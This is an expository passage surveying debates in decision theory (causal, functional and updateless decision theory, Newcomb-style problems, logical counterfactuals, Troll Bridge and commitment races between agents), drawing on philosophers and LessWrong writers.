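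Guaranteed Payoffs can also be costly in less exotic settings. One of the essay's readers imagined a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1, but can back out after losing by saying the bet was a joke. The other party is a good predictor and will honour the bet only if he expects you to. Once you have lost, you are certain that paying will cost you $1, so the rule requires you to back out. Someone known to follow it therefore never collects, while someone who pays after losing gains 50 cents per bet on average.

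### Trusting one's later self

A causal agent can foresee this cost. *Newcombology*, which favours FDT, imagines a scoundrel who offers, before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, to force the agent to one-box in return for $500,000. A causal agent that expects to two-box accepts and ends up with about $500,000 instead of $1,000. An FDT agent one-boxes without paying anyone. *Newcombology* asks why a rational agent should have to pay to be forced to do something it could do for free.

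*Newcombology* gives another example, adapted from the philosopher Jack Spencer. Room 1 offers a guaranteed 35 units of utility. Room 2 contains three boxes, of which the agent may take one. Box C always holds 40. If a predictor expects the agent to take C, she puts 50 in each of A and B. If she expects it to take A or B, she leaves that box empty and puts 100 in the other. She can also foresee the result of any coin the agent might toss. Since A and B always hold 100 between them, a causal agent always expects at least 50 from one of them, so it never takes C. It almost always picks the empty box. Outside the rooms, before any prediction, the agent foresees this and settles for the 35 in Room 1, although it could have had 40 if it had trusted itself to take C.

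In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) turn this idea into a test of rationality. They divide an agent into "agent-moments", each of which makes a single decision. One moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A property of an agent "tiles" if earlier moments trust later ones to keep it. A decision theory that recommends switching to a different theory is in some sense inconsistent, and Demski et al. note that CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

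Their theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it produces, which they treat as a condition of fairness. For any policy that has the agent rewrite itself, there is another that behaves the same way from the start and only appears to do the rewriting. The two policies therefore have the same utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that rewrites it.

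Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses every act in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a choice at another moment that it can't foresee. Trust matters more in UDT 1.0, which picks one act at a time, but an agent facing a coordination problem would have a reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1. Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that such problems don't arise. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's acts to be at least as good too. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

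A further theorem for UDT 1.0 covers an agent that knows its later choices will follow UDT 1.0 but doesn't know what they will be. In exchange, a self-modification may fix only one later response, and the agent must be able to judge how good a later choice will be before working out what it is, like a chess player who knows the value of the next move but not the move.

The test separates two policies that both passed the causal test in Bomb. Before the prediction, an agent that always takes Left has no reason to change itself. An agent that always takes Right would pay up to $100 to become one that takes Left, even though it has no causal reason to take Left when it reads the note. The causal test is weaker because it requires an agent to be content with its act, given what it expects to do elsewhere, but not to trust itself to choose that act.

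A defender of CDT can accept all these theorems, because the verdict depends on when the agent judges. Someone who is certain that the bomb is real and judges acts by their effects from now on would not want to become a Left-taker. A UDT agent trusts its later self because that self will still use the prior it started with. The theorems show that this is consistent, but not that someone looking at a bomb should still judge by that prior.

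### Prediction as a game

The defender who proposed pragmatic FDT replied to the 2026 essay by arguing that some predictors turn a decision into a game. A predictor who acts on what the agent *would* do in a situation that may never arise resembles another player choosing a best response. In the defender's version of Bomb, a hacker can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, and the hacker wastes effort and attracts police attention. The hacker therefore attacks only companies that she expects to pay.

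This game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, the hacker attacks and the company pays, which matches the policy of always taking Right. In the other, the hacker stays away because the company would refuse, which matches always taking Left. The defender concludes that a good policy can require burning in the one case where the predictor errs, and that players of games often accept a loss in one branch for gains in the others.

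Game theory doesn't settle the matter in FDT's favour, though. Many game theorists accept only subgame perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan would still be best at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. The plan to refuse fails this condition because, after an attack, paying costs $100 and refusing costs far more. Subgame perfection is Guaranteed Payoffs in another form. The defender concedes that the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle whether to judge the choice within a branch, as critics do, or the whole policy, as defenders do.

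Ordinarily, if the hacker expects a company to refuse, she leaves it alone, and its managers never have to act on their plan. But if she simulates the managers to predict what they will do, the simulated managers do refuse, and their refusal causes her to leave the company alone. A manager who expects to refuse, and who may be simulated, therefore has a causal reason to refuse. The manager has no such reason if the hacker forms her expectations in some other way.

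The philosopher David Gauthier, whom *Newcombology* describes as a forerunner of FDT, took an intermediate position. He thought it rational to keep a useful commitment unless keeping it would leave the agent worse off than never having made it. The hitchhiker should pay, since without his commitment he would be dead. But someone who has lost the toss in counterfactual mugging should keep the money, since he would still have it if he had made no commitment. Likewise, an agent facing a real bomb should take Right, because an uncommitted agent would have lost only $100. Gauthier's position avoids the most alarming conclusions, but a good predictor will know when he would abandon a commitment, so he will miss the benefits of commitments he wouldn't keep.

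### What a decision theory evaluates

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares confuse a *criterion of rightness* with a *decision procedure* when they argue for FDT. A criterion of rightness determines which acts are right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing acts. In chess, the aim is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of rooks. Yudkowsky and Soares measure theories by how well agents who follow them do, so MacAskill takes them to be looking for the best decision procedure. CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival.

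MacAskill adds that the best procedure depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a parent would be glad to learn their daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that he would hope she followed any other theory if people burned followers of FDT at the stake. Defenders of FDT exclude such worlds as unfair, because agents there are punished for the theory they hold rather than for what they do. But Schwarz points out that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the result depends on what is already in the opaque box.

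MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even if it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates. In Bomb, the same view would favour becoming a Left-taker before the prediction and taking Right after reading the note. It also explains why one would pay the scoundrel for something one could do for free, since his service before the prediction causes the million to be in the box, while one-boxing after the prediction does not.

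Global CDT therefore explains why the agent would want a disposition it considers irrational to act on. Defenders of UDT and FDT see this split as a defect. They want the best policy and the best act to agree, so that an agent never needs to protect itself from its later judgement. One commenter on the 2026 essay attributed the disagreement to different aims, saying that its author wants never to do anything silly in the situation at hand, while Yudkowsky wants the algorithm that yields the most utility overall. Bentham's Bulldog replied that a theory of rational action is false if it gives even one wrong answer, however rare the case, and that how to program an AI is a separate question.

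One could also recommend Left while keeping CDT as a theory of acts. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* treats taking Left as something like cooperating with one's past self, which is a reason from outside decision theory. This makes Left easier to understand, since people keep promises even when doing so harms them. But the agent in Bomb may never have promised anything, and even someone who had promised might doubt that saving an earlier self $100 was worth burning to death.

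## When the uncertainty is about logic

A UDT agent judges its acts by the probabilities it held before it observed anything. In the cases so far, those probabilities concerned coins, predictions and rooms, which the agent couldn't have worked out just by thinking. But an agent with limited time can also be unsure of a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. Piccione and Rubinstein proved their theorem for a fixed list of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. A calculation, however, can change an agent's probabilities when nothing in the world has changed. The agreement between UDT and CDT with SIA is therefore unproven for agents still working out the mathematics.

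### A digit as the coin

Logical counterfactual mugging replaces Omega's coin with a digit of π. Omega picks a digit so far along that the agent assigns probability 1/2 to its being even. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on finding the digit even. Before the agent calculates the digit, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, as it was with the coin.

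*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post, points out that UDT was meant to make precommitment unnecessary, so a UDT agent should pay, but once the agent knows the digit, this is like paying because 2 + 2 = 4. In the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai notes that someone who believes all possible worlds exist has a reason to keep caring about the branch where a coin landed the other way. But it seems to make no sense to believe that impossible worlds exist too.

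If a causal agent with SIA can't calculate the digit, it still pays for the same reason as before. When the digit is odd, Omega can tell a simulation of the agent that the digit is even.

Now suppose the agent calculates the digit before it decides. If the digit is odd, the simulation finds that Omega has lied and concludes that it is a simulation. It pays, because this earns the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent finds that Omega has told the truth, concludes that it is real and keeps its $100. If Omega's action depends only on the simulation's choice, this policy is the best one and earns $50 more on average than always paying. UDT and CDT with SIA both recommend it, and the theorem still holds, because "I calculated odd" and "I calculated even" are two different observations.

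However, Omega has then predicted the wrong thing, because its rule concerns what the agent would do after finding that the digit is even, and the simulated agent found that it was odd. Omega can only get the right prediction from a simulation by making the simulated agent's calculation give the wrong answer.

### Which part of the calculation to change

A commenter on the same post quotes an argument about this from *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 draft report by Martín Soto. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's algorithm unchanged and give it a different observation, which is consistent because the coin could have landed the other way. But if the observation is about a digit, the simulated agent may compute the parity itself and notice the deception. Omega would have to alter some of the agent's computations to match the false parity, and Soto argues that there is no principled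 way to single out the part that computes it.

For example, the agent might calculate the digit with two different formulas, or add it to its neighbours and check the total. If Omega alters only one result, the others will contradict it. If Omega alters them all, it has to decide what else would be different if the digit were even, such as the sum of the first trillion digits or the circumference of a circle. Omega can't use logic to decide where to stop, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

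The commenter points out that an exact simulation of an agent facing a coin will pass any internal check the agent runs. If the agent is uncertain about a digit instead, a check might sometimes reveal that the simulation was tampered with, though a powerful enough Omega could perhaps alter the checks too.

### Having miscalculated

The post suggests getting around the problem by treating the recognition of a mathematical fact as an experience like any other. The agent can't verify all of a long calculation at once, so when it decides whether to pay, it might be an instance that wrongly believes the digit is even. In that case the digit is odd and the mistaken instance's payment benefits the real agent, so no impossible world is needed. The post's own example contains a mistake of this kind. It gives the twentieth digit of π as 8, but the digit is 6, or 4 if one counts the initial 3.

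SIA can handle mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that a calculation gives the wrong parity, and suppose that Omega runs one unaltered simulation if the digit is odd. An agent that has calculated "even" is either the real agent, with a weight of ½(1 − e), or a simulation that has made a mistake, with a weight of ½e. Its credence in being the simulation is therefore *e*, and the causal advantage of paying is

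e × 10,000 − (1 − e) × 100

This is positive only if *e* is above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that makes one mistake in a million calculations expects to lose $99.99 by paying.

Paying would be worth as much as it was before the calculation only if the agent thought it was as likely to be mistaken as not, which amounts to ignoring the calculation. The writer makes a similar point in a footnote about blackmail. Some people defend refusing to pay by arguing that the victim might be only a simple computation in the blackmailer's head. This argument gives FDT's answer only if the victim is completely agnostic about whether their experience is happening at all.

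Omega can restore the original treatment by rerunning the simulation after an odd digit until one run mistakenly calculates "even", then responding to what that run does. If *e* is one in a million, this will take about a million runs. There is then one misled instance after every odd digit, however small *e* is. The agent's credence in being that instance is 1/(2 − e), or about 1/2, and the causal advantage of paying is again about $4,950.

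The commenter who quotes Soto describes a similar search, for agents as close as possible to the real one except that they believe the wrong digit. But the commenter warns that a malfunctioning agent is a poor stand-in for a working one, and cites Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Drescher imagines a careful person who steps into a dangerous street because cosmic rays have disrupted their judgement. What happens to them is a poor guide to what would happen if they crossed with their judgement intact. Likewise, whatever made an instance miscalculate the digit may also have changed its willingness to pay. The search also finds no such agents if the agent's program runs without error.

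The proposal therefore restores an SIA-style treatment only for agents that make mistakes often, or for an Omega that collects the rare ones.

### If a function returned something else

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give. In logical counterfactual mugging, only Omega's prediction seems to require one. FDT requires one for every choice, a feature Schwarz criticised in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

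The "if … then" of ordinary logic isn't enough for this purpose. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it acts on what it can prove about each choice. If it takes the $5, the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because its first half is false. Some agents of this kind can prove such a sentence before they choose, by an argument like the one that makes two FairBots cooperate, and they take the $5 because of the proof. One repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent does something else if it ever proves that it will do a particular act. An agent with sound axioms and this rule can't prove in advance what it will do.

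Evidential reasoning has trouble here too. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski discusses a puzzle called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 to an agent and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10 to the agent, if the agent crosses and its mathematical axioms are inconsistent. The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
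2. If I cross anyway, I will have acted against my own proof, which can only happen if my axioms are inconsistent.
3. The troll will then blow up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.

The agent has shown that if it can prove that crossing leads to disaster, then crossing does lead to disaster. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing leads to disaster, so it never crosses, however much it trusts its axioms. But if it had crossed, it would have been fine.

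Demski argues that what an agent expects *if it were to* act should match what it expects *given that* it acts, since otherwise a bookmaker could exploit the agent. He suggests that these expectations need to match only in real situations. They could differ inside a hypothetical, such as the first step of the Troll Bridge argument, which would stop the proof. He hadn't yet constructed a theory with this property, and he says that none of the proposals he considers will handle counterfactual mugging.

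*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* tries to avoid impossible suppositions by erasing some of what the agent knows. When an agent faces full glass boxes and a perfect predictor, only one choice is consistent with what it knows. Erasing enough of that knowledge makes several choices consistent with the rest, so they can be compared. But the method needs a rule for what to erase, and different rules may lead to different choices.

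When a predictor runs copies of an agent that uses CDT with SIA, the agent only has to imagine this one instance of itself acting differently, which is an ordinary physical event. It doesn't need logical counterfactuals, which suppose that the function computed by all the instances returns a different value.

This advantage is smaller when there are no copies. Cooper and colleagues can extend the theorem to other predictors because they assume a dependence function, which gives the predictor's behaviour for every policy the agent might have. But many programs carry out the same policy, so if a predictor studies the agent's program, its behaviour under a different policy may depend on which program the agent would have been running. The theorem takes the dependence function as given, so it can't help an agent that is unsure about it.

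### An agent that simulates its predictor

Taylor stated the theorem in a general setting in 2016, but warned that it wasn't clear how to extend it beyond Cartesian environments to problems where an agent may need to be updateless about logic. She gave the example of an agent that simulates its predictor.

In the usual version, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has much less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's program, but it can prove some general facts about it. The agent runs the predictor's program, learns whether the opaque box is full, and then takes both boxes, since this gains it $1,000 either way. The predictor can work out that the agent will do this, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent's extra computing power leaves it worse off, because it works out the prediction before choosing. An agent that would take only the opaque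 box whatever it learned would have been just as easy to predict, and would have got $1,000,000.

SIA gives the agent no reason to one-box, because the predictor never ran a copy of the agent. The theorem doesn't apply as stated because it assumes a Cartesian environment, where the agent's observations come from the state of the world and its policy matters only through its acts. Here, the agent gets its crucial information by thinking, and the predictor responds to how the agent will use that information.

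UDT's recommendation depends on the version. Dai says in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* that the first versions, UDT 1.0 and 1.1, do update on logical facts. He tried to change this in UDT 2 but doesn't find the result very satisfying. An agent that updates on the prediction it has worked out will take both boxes, as a causal agent does, while one that still uses the probabilities it had before running the predictor will one-box. CDT with SIA therefore disagrees with UDT here only if UDT is updateless about logic too.

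### Choosing a prior

An updateless agent that is uncertain about a coin toss should fairly clearly use its prior from before the toss, but there is no such obvious point at which to fix a prior over logical facts. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski describes the problem as a mismatch between UDT, which requires a fixed prior, and accounts of logical uncertainty, which have to explain how a reasoner's beliefs should change as it thinks for longer.

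An agent that uses a prior from too late in the process refuses to pay, because that prior already includes the digit. If the prior is from too early, the agent may not know enough mathematics to understand Omega's offer. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the agent should be updateless enough to pay, but not so updateless that it is "totally ignorant of the structure of the problem" and does something random.

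Demski has in mind logical induction, the leading account of logical uncertainty, which treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. If one trader calculates a digit of π and bets accordingly, the reasoner comes to know the digit. Demski sees no natural way for the reasoner to consider that it might be in a simulation where Omega has altered the trader's calculation. This is also an obstacle to the SIA treatment of mistakes, which requires the agent to give some credence to having *seemed* to calculate "even" when the digit is odd.

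Demski tried hard to turn logical uncertainty into a fixed prior, but came to think this was probably doomed. He wanted instead to find out how an agent could learn to act updatelessly. In the glass-box version of Newcomb's problem, experience alone can't teach an agent what would follow from taking both full boxes. But the agent can run its own program with the sight of a full box as input to find out what it would do, and it can observe that it gets no full box in the rounds when it would have taken both. Demski thought these two sources of data should be enough to learn from, although he hadn't managed to combine them into a working method.

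*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes that we already have logical counterfactuals we trust, in the form of axioms that can prove how much an agent would have earned with a different strategy. It then uses these axioms to construct a substitute for updatelessness. This would leave logical counterfactuals as the main unsolved problem.

### Learning and committing

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, responds to a claim that superintelligent AI systems will avoid conflict because they will be updateless. He argues that the choice of prior always involves a trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend on a piece of information can respond better to its situation, but it may lose the benefits of a commitment.

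If the agent knows exactly what the information will be useful for, it can get the benefits of both knowing it and not knowing it. For example, it could work out a digit of π when a quiz host asks for it, then forget the digit before Omega arrives. Usually, though, it can't foresee every situation in which it will want to know something or wish it didn't.

The trade-off matters most between agents with conflicting aims, as in the game of Chicken. In one version, two players each get 2 if both give way and 0 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. A player could wait to see what her rival does and then make the best response, but a rival who predicts this will be aggressive, leaving her with 1. If she instead commits to being aggressive before she learns anything about her rival, she expects to get 3*q*, where *q* is the probability she assigns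 to the rival giving way. She therefore commits if *q* is above 1/3. If both players start with *q* at 1/2, each expects 1.5 from committing, so both commit and get 0.

Just thinking about a rival can reveal what they will do, so each player has a reason to commit before thinking further. Researchers call this a commitment race. An agent can't avoid the race by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use. A rival can exploit that decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, and if it doesn't, the agent has committed in advance.

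Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise this picture of updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because learning just means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent needn't avoid information, and said his argument didn't assume otherwise. The agent still has to decide beforehand which facts its acts should depend on, and agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions. Soto saw no convincing argument that most superintelligences would end up with beliefs that allow them to coordinate.

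A commenter suggested that agents should update on their computations but not on their observations. Such agents would pay Omega when it tosses a coin, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. They would lose money in logical counterfactual mugging, which the commenter was willing to accept. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between computations and observations, though he said this might not matter in practice. He was more worried that other agents might not follow the same rule, and might gain by committing before thinking.

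The commenter's rule would make UDT and CDT with SIA agree, an advantage not mentioned in the discussion. Followers of both theories would refuse Omega once they had reliably calculated an even digit, and would take two boxes after running the predictor. But the rule would produce this agreement by giving up the policies that looked best before the calculation.

Another reader proposed discouraging aggressive commitments by sometimes being aggressive in return. With the payoffs above, a player who does this more than a third of the time leaves a committed rival with less than 2, the payoff each would get if both gave way. But this also reduces her own payoff from 1 to less than 2/3. Soto asked why she would want to do this after learning that her rival was already committed, and pointed out that the rival might have a policy of punishing it.

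One reader thought game theory was the real obstacle, and that people can get what they want from a decision theory only in simple, single-player problems. Soto largely agreed, but thought practical measures might greatly reduce the difficulty in the situations agents actually face.
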